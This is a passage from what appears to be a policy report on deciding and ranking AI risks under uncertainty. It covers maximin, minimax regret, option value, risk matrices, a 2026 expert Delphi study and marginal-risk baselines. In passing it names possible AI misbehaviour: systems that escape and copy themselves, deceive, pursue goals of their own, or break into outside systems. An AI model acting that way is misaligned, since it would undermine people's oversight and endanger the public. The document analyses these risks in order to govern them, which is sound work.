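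A better response is to become more suspicious as claims get bigger. A policy might plausibly save ten lives, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the estimate. If a claim is ten times larger but a hundred times less likely to be true, its expected value is a tenth as large. Discounting claims this way protects officials from people who just assert bigger numbers. It helps less with warnings of extinction, because the number of deaths comes from the size of the world's population, not from exaggeration by whoever gives the warning. Phillips-Robins therefore wants officials to use the numbers as a guide and to require a convincing explanation in words whenever the case for a policy depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

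### Maximin and catastrophic harm

Under maximin, the official compares only the worst result of each action, the lowest v(a, s) over all states. The official needs only a list of possible results and a ranking of how bad they are, not their probabilities.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments take special precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a version of it to AI and concludes that it would justify regulating against existential risk even without conclusive evidence. Sunstein also thinks governments should choose the cheapest way to reduce such a risk, so the principle would not support a ban if a less expensive measure gave the same protection.

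Much of the philosophical support for maximin comes from John Rawls, who thought it suitable only in special circumstances. Rawls gave three conditions:

1. The person choosing cannot assign probabilities, or has very little confidence in them.
2. They care little about anything they might gain beyond what maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to results that they could hardly accept.

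The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, turned these conditions into a precautionary principle. In his example, one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea of the odds. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic for the principle to apply.

Tokson considers AI a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, and concludes that meaningful regulation is better than leaving AI unregulated or waiting to see what happens. Tokson supported SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom later vetoed, as a small first step.

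But a strict user of maximin would have rejected most bills of this kind. In the earlier example, the worst result without the safety rule is a loss of $1,000 billion. The rule only halves the chance of the disaster, so the worst result with it is the same loss plus the rule's $2 billion cost, or $1,002 billion. Phillips-Robins similarly argues that maximin gives officials no guidance on pandemics, because no policy removes the possibility of one. This is a serious problem for applying maximin to AI, since safety testing and monitoring also lower the chance of a disaster without eliminating it.

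The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a softer version of maximin that avoids that problem. The official calculates each action's expected value under every credible probability, then chooses the action whose worst expected value is best. If the credible range is 0.01% to 5%, the worst expected loss is $50 billion without the rule and $27 billion with it ($25 billion from the remaining risk and $2 billion in costs), so the official adopts the rule. This approach seems closer to what Tokson has in mind. However, the most alarmed expert counted as credible now decides the outcome, so people will argue about whom to include.

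### Risks created by precaution

In 2024 Sunstein wrote that eliminating the worst case is a bad idea when it is very expensive, prevents large benefits or even "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own.

Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities. It also faces as many lesser hazards, some of which are extremely bad and have a 90% chance of happening. Eliminating any of these dangers is expensive. Under maximin, the society spends heavily on the catastrophes, and after dealing with even one, it might have nothing left for the harms that are very likely. This is a fair warning to AI regulators, who could easily spend all their resources on preventing loss of control while fraud continues.

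The second situation does not meet Rawls's condition that people care little about what they would gain. AI's possible benefits include new medicines and much greater wealth, which most people care about a great deal. In Sunstein's example, a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. An official who followed maximin would ban it to avoid a trivial loss. Sunstein thinks maximax, the rule of choosing the action with the best possible result, can even make sense when two options have similar downsides and one has a far better upside.

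The third situation is the most awkward for supporters of precaution, because the worst case of a restriction may be as bad as the worst case of the technology. In Phillips-Robins's examples, research on dangerous pathogens might start the next pandemic or help stop it, missile defence might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. If banning AI and building it could both end in catastrophe, an official can't choose between them by deciding to be cautious.

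This objection is much stronger against bans than against modest rules. Both policies have worst cases, but that does not make those cases equally likely, and a claimed risk from regulation needs a causal path and evidence just as a claimed risk from AI does. Someone who says that safety tests will prevent a cure should be able to explain how a few weeks of testing would do so. A permanent ban on advanced AI, by contrast, could prevent every future cure that depends on such systems.

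There is also some historical reason to be careful with maximin. Its earlier defenders used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as leading examples, and Sunstein now says these examples look "badly out of date". The defenders underestimated what people would lose by avoiding the worst case.

Sunstein still supports maximin in some cases. It makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the options offer similar gains, and avoiding the worst case does not require giving up too much. An official can often judge roughly whether these conditions hold without any probabilities. Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable where an unknown chance of catastrophe makes it imprudent to wait and learn, and includes AI among the examples.

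### The argument for cost-benefit analysis of extreme risks

Phillips-Robins goes further than Sunstein and argues that American agencies should use cost-benefit analysis even for extinction risks. The main reason, which professional forecasters also give, is that everyone relies on probabilities whether or not they admit it. People who say that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the train, and they wouldn't if they thought an attack at all likely.

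Sunstein replies that choices can imply probabilities even when the chooser knows nothing about the odds. His two Labradors make decisions about cars and strangers, and an observer could infer probabilities from their behavior. The observer would learn what the dogs expect but nothing about how dangerous the cars are. This seems right, and it also applies to experts who have no relevant data.

Phillips-Robins makes a better argument using the example of a new heart drug. The drug would probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious problem that would harm millions. An official who follows maximin must reject the drug. To avoid such results, supporters of maximin say that it applies only to harms above some threshold of plausibility. But Phillips-Robins points out that setting a threshold requires probabilities, and says that officials who have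 them might as well do the full analysis.

An official can have good reason to think a probability is above 0.4% without being able to say what it is, just as a doctor can tell that a patient has a fever without using a thermometer. That kind of evidence is enough for a threshold or break-even test, but not for a full expected-value calculation.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret takes account of lost benefits, which maximin can ignore, and does not require probabilities. The regret of action a in state s is the highest value the official could have achieved if they had known that s was the true state of the world, minus v(a, s). The official chooses the action whose largest regret across the states is smallest. The official needs to know the value of each outcome, since a ranking is not enough to calculate differences.

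Suppose a ban would certainly prevent the $1,000 billion disaster but cost $600 billion in lost benefits. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars.

| Action | Cost if AI is dangerous | Cost if AI is harmless | Regret if dangerous | Regret if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 600 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Permit | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

Under maximin the official bans the technology, because the worst possible loss is $600 billion with a ban and $1,000 billion without one. Under minimax regret the official permits it, because the largest possible regret is $400 billion from permitting it and $600 billion from banning it. Minimax regret would favor the ban if the ban cost less than $500 billion.

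An official who gave the disaster a 50% chance and used expected value would also switch at $500 billion. With two actions and two states, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value with equal odds. Sunstein rejects treating unknown possibilities as equally likely because it is arbitrary. An official who would not want to defend a 50% chance of catastrophe in public should be wary of minimax regret here, since it gives the same results.

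The choice can also depend on options that nobody would choose. A third option might be a programme of defences that would also prevent the disaster. It would cost $900 billion, but other countries would repay $700 billion if the danger proved real. The lowest possible cost in a dangerous world would then be $200 billion, so the largest regret from permitting AI would rise to $800 billion. The largest regret from the ban would stay at $600 billion, and the defence programme's would be $900 billion. The official would now choose the ban, although nothing about banning or permitting AI has changed.

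Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, also compares the losses from false alarms and missed warnings, but accounts for how likely each is. In Kaivanto's model, the regulator blocks AI when the expected loss from a false alarm is small compared with that from a missed warning, allows AI when it is comparatively large, and waits and monitors in between.

The middle zone exists only if science can help distinguish dangerous AI from safe AI. When it can't, or when the public no longer trusts it to, the regulator has to block or allow AI according to which mistake has the larger expected loss. Groups with different views of the losses will then demand opposite policies, as they do in much of the argument about extinction. Kaivanto also points out that the loss from a mistaken precaution depends on the particular measure, so officials have to specify the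 measure before they can compare losses.

### Irreversibility and option value

An official can often wait to decide, though all three of these rules can make the decision look like a single choice that the official must make today. The value of waiting depends on what can be undone later.

In one sense every loss is irreversible. As Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein distinguishes two more useful meanings, one of which covers losses different in kind from anything that could replace them, such as the extinction of a species. Such a loss need not be infinitely bad, so a person can regard human extinction as unlike any other harm without accepting the arithmetic of Pascal's wager.

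The other meaning concerns flexibility, which Sunstein explains by comparing it to financial options. An investor might buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine today, in order to be able to mine it if costs fall. Under Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should likewise pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so Sunstein describes this attitude toward climate change as "act, then learn". For a product not yet on sale, the same principle could mean keeping it off the market while researchers study it.

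Claims that a harm is irreversible need separate evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that severe disruption is not permanent loss if people could still recover, and that failure to recover by some arbitrary date does not prove permanence either. A long power cut, for example, could cause many irreversible deaths, but the country could still rebuild its grid. To calculate the chance of reaching a permanent end through a catastrophe, the paper multiplies the chance of the catastrophe by the chance that it leads to such an end. If those were 2% and 10%, the result would be 0.2%.

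### A two-period example

A regulator has to decide whether to permit a product that yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is, it causes a harm of 150 at the end of its first period of use, and people stop using it.

Permitting the product now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. There is a 90% chance of another 10 in the second, for an expected benefit of 9, and a 10% chance of the harm, for an expected loss of 15. The expected total is 10 + 9 − 15 = 4, so a simple cost-benefit test would favour permitting it at once.

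Suppose instead that the regulator waits for one period while researchers find out whether the product is dangerous. Society gives up the first 10. The regulator then permits the product only if it is safe, which gives a 90% chance of 10, an expected value of 9. Waiting is better by 5, which is the option value.

In general, the regulator lists what the research might find and works out the value of the best action after each finding. They then average those values, weighted by how likely each finding is, subtract the costs of the research, and compare the result with the value of the best action available today. This is a form of expected value calculation, so it needs probabilities for the harm and an estimate of what people will learn. The table gives the results when two of the assumptions change.

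| Assumptions | Permit now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Research reveals any danger during the wait, and the harm is 150 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, but early withdrawal limits the harm to 15 | 17.5 | 9 |
| Only use reveals the danger, and the harm is 150 | 4 | 0 |

The first row resembles a decision to publish the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and outside experts could test the model before its release. A short delay could be worthwhile even if publication is expected to do more good than harm.

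In the second row, the expected harm from permitting the product is only 1.5, so the value of permitting it is 10 + 9 − 1.5 = 17.5. This case resembles a chatbot that runs only on its developer's computers, where the developer can change it or switch it off. But that limits the harm only if someone notices it and acts quickly. Even then, switching off the original would not stop thieves who had copied the model's weights.

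Whether people can stop the harm early may matter more than its exact probability. In the first row, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 7%. In the second, permitting the product is better until that chance reaches 67%. An official who knows which row applies would therefore make the same choice whether the risk is 10% or 30%.

In the third row, the regulator learns nothing by waiting a period. The product would then have one period left, with 10 in benefits and 15 in expected harm, so the regulator would keep it off the market and waiting would be worth 0. The effects of chatbots on jobs and local newspapers are probably like this, because researchers can learn only a little about them before many people use the technology.

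### Learning from use

Howell's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) argues that regulators cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell prefers rules for particular uses, together with insurance and other ways of compensating victims. This approach is sensible when the harm is small enough to compensate, but it doesn't work for a catastrophe that bankrupts the insurers or leaves nobody alive to compensate.

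There is often a middle option between full use and no use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, compares a limited pilot with full deployment and with waiting. At a small cost, a pilot lets a company learn things about its own organisation that it would not learn by waiting. The study also cautions that making a decision in stages gives the chooser a real option only if they can stop, their possible loss is limited, and they still have a meaningful decision to make later. A trial of an AI tutor in ten schools could meet those conditions, but a trial of an AI system that might escape and copy itself would not, because even a small trial could lead to an unlimited loss.

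*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that people learn about both by using it and as time passes. It proposes an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps how much a company can scale up the technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The paper proves that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company has privately learned or how far it disregards harm to others. A company that scales up more slowly than the cap allows also preserves society's ability to stop later.

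Even with this proof, the regulator still has to judge how dangerous the technology is. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that everyone starts with the same probability that it is harmful, and the regulator uses that probability to set the cap. The worst cases they consider are about the company's knowledge and motives.

Waiting may also help by giving researchers time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. Running an existing model carries some risk each month, and training a stronger one adds more. Developers who only slow down spend more months exposed to the first risk and do nothing about the second, so they have to use the extra time for safety research that works.

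In Gan's main scenario, the danger from the final model is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times to reach the ceiling. If developers put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them take about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can fulfil both promises.

Gan also studies a policy under which developers do safety research first and then develop at the usual pace. If safety research is just productive enough for that policy to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures should not guide policy directly, because they come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how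 much safety research reduces the danger. But they show that the benefits of a pause depend on what researchers can do with the time.

### Rules that are hard to undo

The two-period example assumes that the regulator lifts the ban as soon as researchers find that the product is safe. The ban may last longer, because companies that benefit from it may lobby to keep it and officials may fear blame for a later accident more than they value benefits that nobody has seen.

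Suppose lawmakers would lift the ban only one time in three when the evidence supports lifting it. Waiting is then worth 3 instead of 9, which is less than the 4 from permitting the product now. The regulator should wait only if the chance that lawmakers would lift the ban in that case is at least 44%. A law that expires unless lawmakers renew it would raise the chance that the ban ends when it should.

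Permission can also be hard to withdraw. Once hospitals or banks depend on an AI system, switching it off causes harm, and the companies selling it can afford lobbyists to fight the withdrawal. A regulator who permits a product on the assumption that early withdrawal will limit the harm to 15 should therefore check that someone has the power to withdraw it and would be willing to do so.

Koh and Sanguanmoo deal with part of this problem. Of the policies that give their guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. But in their model the regulator acts for society as a whole, so the result doesn't cover a regulator influenced by lobbying.

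### Which rule to use

An official can start with the break-even point, because it takes the least information. If a duty to report AI-enabled fraud would be worth its cost even at the lowest credible estimate of the losses, the official doesn't need to argue about maximin. When credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the official can ask what would be hard to undo and whether a delay would reveal enough to change the decision.

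Maximin is for severe harms where neither method settles the matter and a precaution would remove the worst case without giving up much. Keeping AI systems out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is a good candidate because it would remove one route to accidental war and require little sacrifice. A permanent ban on advanced AI would mean giving up a great deal, so its supporters need evidence that the danger is likely, not just possible.

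## Ranking AI risks against each other

A decision rule helps an official choose what to do about one risk, but a regulator has to deal with many at once. If it can afford ten investigators, it needs some kind of ranking to decide how many should work on fraud, how many on cyberattacks and how many on loss of control. The order depends heavily on choices that the ranking's makers could reasonably have made differently, so rankings tend to look more objective than they are.

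### How to build a ranking

A regulator can build a ranking in five steps:

1. Define each risk precisely enough that two people would sort the same incident in the same way.
2. Set a severity scale that makes different harms comparable, such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy.
3. Estimate how likely each risk is to reach each level of severity within a fixed period.
4. Judge how far people could reverse the harm, and how tractable the risk is, meaning how much of it the available measures would remove and at what cost.
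5. Compare the results and decide where to put staff and money.

The standard approach concentrates on severity and likelihood. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to multiply each risk's impact by its likelihood and divide their efforts in proportion to the result. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, also tells organisations to set priorities, because resources are finite and some risks are worse than others. The fourth step matters because dividing effort in proportion to expected harm can waste money, since the largest risk may be one that nobody knows how to reduce.

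The estimates should come from specific chains of events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends mapping each path from a hazard to a harm, then estimating its likelihood and severity. "Cyberattacks", for example, covers both the theft of card numbers and a long power cut. A single estimate for the whole category would hide the fact that card theft is common, while no cyberattack has caused a long power cut on a large scale.

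Safety engineers also distinguish inherent risk, which exists before anyone takes precautions, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. A ranking that uses inherent risk for pandemics and residual risk for fraud would be meaningless.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a matrix for AI that scores each from 1 to 5. In its example, a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1% and a likelihood of 5 means a chance above 90%. Severity 1 is a mild inconvenience and severity 5 is a death or a loss of more than $10 million. Officials multiply the two scores and give most attention to the risks with the highest products.

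*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) notes that risk matrices are popular partly because they are easy to use and explain. It favors a four-by-four grid, which has no middle score for a hesitant assessor to choose.

The arithmetic doesn't work. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 defects, many of which arise because the scores only indicate order. In the AI example, a risk with likelihood 5 is more than 90 times as likely as one with likelihood 1, but the matrix treats it as five times as likely.

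A risk matrix can put two risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats the risk analyst Tony Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated with a matrix from an American military standard. One leak loses an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other loses 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency. An ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak gets medium priority, while the second gets high priority. But the first leak loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, which is over five times as much as the second.

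A risk matrix squeezes a wide range of values into a few boxes, which distorts catastrophic risks the most. On the AI scale, a fraud that costs $20 million and a pandemic that kills 20 million people both get the top severity score. A chance of 0.9% and a chance of one in a million both get the lowest likelihood score. An official who thinks the chance is somewhere between 0.01% and 5% also has no way to record that range in the matrix.

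Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when more severe risks tend to be less likely. AI risks probably fit this pattern, since AI is used for fraud every day but has never caused human extinction.

Krisper would replace risk matrices with real quantities, each given as a range. This is clearly better for fraud or power cuts, where people can collect data. For extinction, the range would be so wide that the calculation could support almost any ranking, although officials would at least see how little they know.

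*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggests that developers could give consequence more weight than likelihood because catastrophic AI risks are so uncertain. That would keep a risk matrix from ranking rare disasters too low. But someone has to choose the weight, and a large enough one would rank risks almost entirely by how bad they could be. A matrix is therefore safer for sorting risks into rough groups than for deciding which of two similar risks comes first.

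### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues published the largest attempt so far to compare AI risks in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which researchers survey the same experts several times, show them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, and let them revise their own answers.

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on it. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

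Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. The 24 risks ranged from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear in the table.

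| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
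| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

Experts ranked AI risks against each other under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

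Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigation, none of the 24 fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

The experts also rated who was most exposed to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it. They thought AI users and the public were the most exposed, and governments and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible.

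### Problems with the Delphi estimates

The threshold for catastrophe covers very different events. A rich country could recover from a loss of $100 billion, whereas a worldwide dictatorship might be permanent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent one might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Two experts who gave the same risk a 20% chance of catastrophe may have imagined very different events.

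The financial threshold was particularly hard to apply. In their comments, several experts treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. One of them thought AI-assisted scams had already passed that level, and another thought the damage from false information had. But the panel as a whole gave false information only a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, so most members must have disagreed with that expert about the facts or read the scale differently.

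One expert showed how a change that benefits society could count as a catastrophe. If a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would together lose $100 billion, even if everyone else gained more. The expert also asked how to rate a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, since the scale has no level for it.

Experts rated only risks in fields they said they knew, so a different group rated each risk. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Some groups may have overrated their own subject more than others.

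A separate question avoided this problem by letting everyone choose up to three of the 24 risks as their main concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralization came second with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it ranked only 20th by severity. Some experts may have been counting harms that the severity scale did not capture, or reacting to recent news.

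Saeri and colleagues kept the mitigation scenario vague on purpose because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor experts' answers without meaning much to them. But one expert could have imagined voluntary safety tests while another imagined compulsory licensing, so the results can't show what any particular law would achieve.

Forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. This is partly because the 2022 tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi study set it at 1 million deaths or one of several other harms. Specialists also tend to give higher estimates than skilled forecasters. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from who was asked.

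Saeri and colleagues write that many risk governance systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. They cite guidelines for dams, but dam engineers can draw on records of failures and well-tested physics. The Delphi figures are averages of personal beliefs, as the researchers note. They are good evidence of what specialists worry about, but they don't justify applying a dam safety threshold to AI.

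### How the order changes with the question

Even someone who accepts every Delphi figure can rank the risks in several ways. The table compares four of them:

- Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims.
- Weapons and cyberattacks covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others.
- Power centralization means that AI concentrates wealth and power in a few hands.
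- Competitive dynamics means that companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigation | Approximate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% | 10 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% | 9 points |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% | 7 points |
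| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% | 10 points |

The ranking depends on whether a regulator considers current risk, the reduction mitigation could achieve, or the risk that would remain. Dangerous capabilities are the greatest risk now, and competitive dynamics the smallest. Competitive dynamics tie for the largest reduction in absolute terms and clearly have the largest proportional reduction, with mitigation removing 58% of the risk, compared with 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for power centralization. After mitigation, dangerous capabilities and weapons tie for the highest remaining risk at 12%, with power centralization just behind.

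Environmental harm rises even further in the ranking. It was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but its 12% chance of catastrophe after mitigation puts it level with the top two. A regulator planning for the risks that remain after ordinary precautions would therefore pay much more attention to it than one using the business-as-usual ranking. That regulator would also need to remember that only 34 people claimed expertise in the subject.

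The ranking also depends on the choice of average. Saeri and colleagues ordered the risks by mean severity across all five levels, which put false information in the top five and left AI misalignment out. But misalignment had a higher chance of catastrophe, about 17% compared with 12.8%, so an official who cares mainly about the worst outcomes would rank it above false information.

Ranking risks by their present level helps a regulator decide what to investigate, and ranking them by their remaining level helps decide where society needs emergency plans or stronger rules. Ranking them by reduction is the best starting point for deciding how to spend money, but the regulator also needs to know the cost, which the study did not estimate. Suppose reducing the risk from competitive dynamics by 10 points would cost $10 billion, and reducing the risk from power centralization by 7 points would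 cost $1 billion. A regulator with a limited budget should start with power centralization, even though the reduction is smaller.

### Sorting by urgency and consequences

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, avoids numerical scores. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and its contributors included university researchers and several large Chinese technology companies. They sorted situations by two qualities:

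- Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it can spread and how long people have to intervene.
- Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether people could reverse it.

The two qualities give four kinds of situation, each with its own response.

| | Limited consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
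| More urgent | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before release and keep the means to intervene |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review periodically | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

A wave of voice-cloning scams would call for quick warnings and help for victims. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon would call for testing before release and the option to delay it. AI's gradual effects on employment would call for years of monitoring. An office chatbot that makes small mistakes would need only ordinary quality checks.

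This method has an advantage over a single list because different risks often need different kinds of work. A regulator can send warnings about scams and test models for biological weapons risks without first deciding which is worse.

It also accounts properly for reversibility. The Delphi scale mentions irreversible damage in a few of its descriptions but does not rate reversibility separately, so a loss that people could repair in a year can get the same score as one they could never repair. Developers already use a similar idea in their safety frameworks, which typically cover a narrow set of risks that are both severe and irreversible, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

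The World Internet Conference supports its judgements with safety tests, incident records and expert opinion. It considers crime and other misuse, unreliable information and failures in critical systems the most pressing, while evidence on catastrophic risks still comes mainly from tests and experts. One of its sources is a monitor of media reports run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. These totals can rise because journalists write more about AI, so they don't measure how fast harm is growing.

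The lack of numbers also has drawbacks. Two officials could put the same situation in different boxes, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The method doesn't help a regulator divide its budget between quick responses and testing before release. It also doesn't rate likelihood separately, so a far-fetched disaster that would happen quickly could end up in the same box as a well-supported one. A regulator should therefore check that a scenario has enough support before sorting it this way.

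### What AI adds to existing hazards

Fraud, pandemics and cyberattacks all existed before modern AI, so their absolute risk, meaning the whole hazard, differs from their marginal risk, meaning the difference that a new AI system makes compared with some baseline. Ranking hazards by absolute risk can give the opposite order to ranking them by marginal risk. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a deadly pandemic is 2% without AI and 2.5% with it, and the chance of a long blackout caused by hackers is 0.1% without AI and 1% with it. The pandemic has the higher absolute risk, but the blackout has the higher marginal risk, because AI raises its chance by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the pandemic.

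A health ministry stocking up on masks should consider the whole 2.5% risk, but an AI regulator deciding which model abilities to restrict should consider the 0.5 percentage points that AI adds, because restricting AI can't remove the other 2%.

The Delphi study did not make clear whether experts should rate all the harm involved or only the difference from a world without AI, and one expert asked which was meant. Vasco Grilo, commenting on a post that announced the study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), wondered how much the estimates would change if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. If they would hardly change, the experts might have been blaming AI for dangers that would exist without it.

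The choice of baseline matters just as much. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines, including human performance, the models available in an earlier year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. It found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models in some way. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would do this only if overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and that it would still protect its model better than the rival did.

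This has some logic, since one company's strict safeguards achieve less when criminals can use another company's model. But a company would need to know what its rival's model can do and how well protected it is, which is hard to establish even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the company's danger threshold.

Williams and colleagues add that some harms grow with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice to people in a mental health crisis, a second chatbot with equally weak safeguards will probably harm additional people. They also doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

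Small increases can also build up unnoticed. Suppose the chance of a blackout rose from 0.1% to 1% because nine models in a row each added 0.1 percentage points. Every developer could truthfully report a tiny increase over what was already available, even though the total risk had risen tenfold. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore asks developers to state whether their baseline includes existing AI models. A public ranking would capture the full increase if it compared every model with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023.

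A discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gives a more extreme example, in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2% with all three developers and 96% with only two, so each developer can say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. A regulator that looked only at marginal risk would therefore see no reason to stop any of them, even though together they make disaster almost certain.

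### Signs of an unsound ranking

A regulator can test a ranking by making small, reasonable changes to its method and checking whether the order stays the same. Saeri and colleagues admit that small changes to their severity scale could move some risks above or below the 10% line. Whether a risk gets any staff should therefore not depend on the difference between 9.8% and 10.2%.

The categories also need testing, because splitting or merging risks can change their rank. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national weapons programmes and lone criminals with ordinary AI tools. If the researchers had split its 21% into two unrelated risks of about 11% each, both would have ranked below power centralization, although the total danger would have been the same.

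The risk categories also overlap, so a regulator that adds up their scores will count some disasters twice. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two Delphi risks, and a race between companies contributes to other harms on the list.

Another warning sign is a precise ranking without a measure of uncertainty. In the Delphi study, the confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics overlap considerably, and three of the top five risks have the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. Officials could reasonably treat the top four as a group, but they shouldn't cut one programme to fund another because of a difference of half a percentage point.

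A harm may also get a low rating because the scale doesn't cover it. Saeri and colleagues left the welfare of AI systems out of their main charts because none of their ten kinds of harm covered it. Slow, accumulating harms are also easy to miss, since a five-year scale may cover only their early stages.

Testing a ranking method on well-documented hazards also helps. If a risk matrix puts two fuel leaks in the wrong order even though anyone can measure the fuel, a regulator has no reason to trust how it ranks loss of control over AI.

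The ranking may also be out of date. The Delphi experts gave their last ratings in November 2025, before most of the known cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems, and those cases might change their estimates for loss of control. A regulator that wants to use the ranking now should ask the same experts the same questions again.

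## Matching regulation to the strength of the evidence

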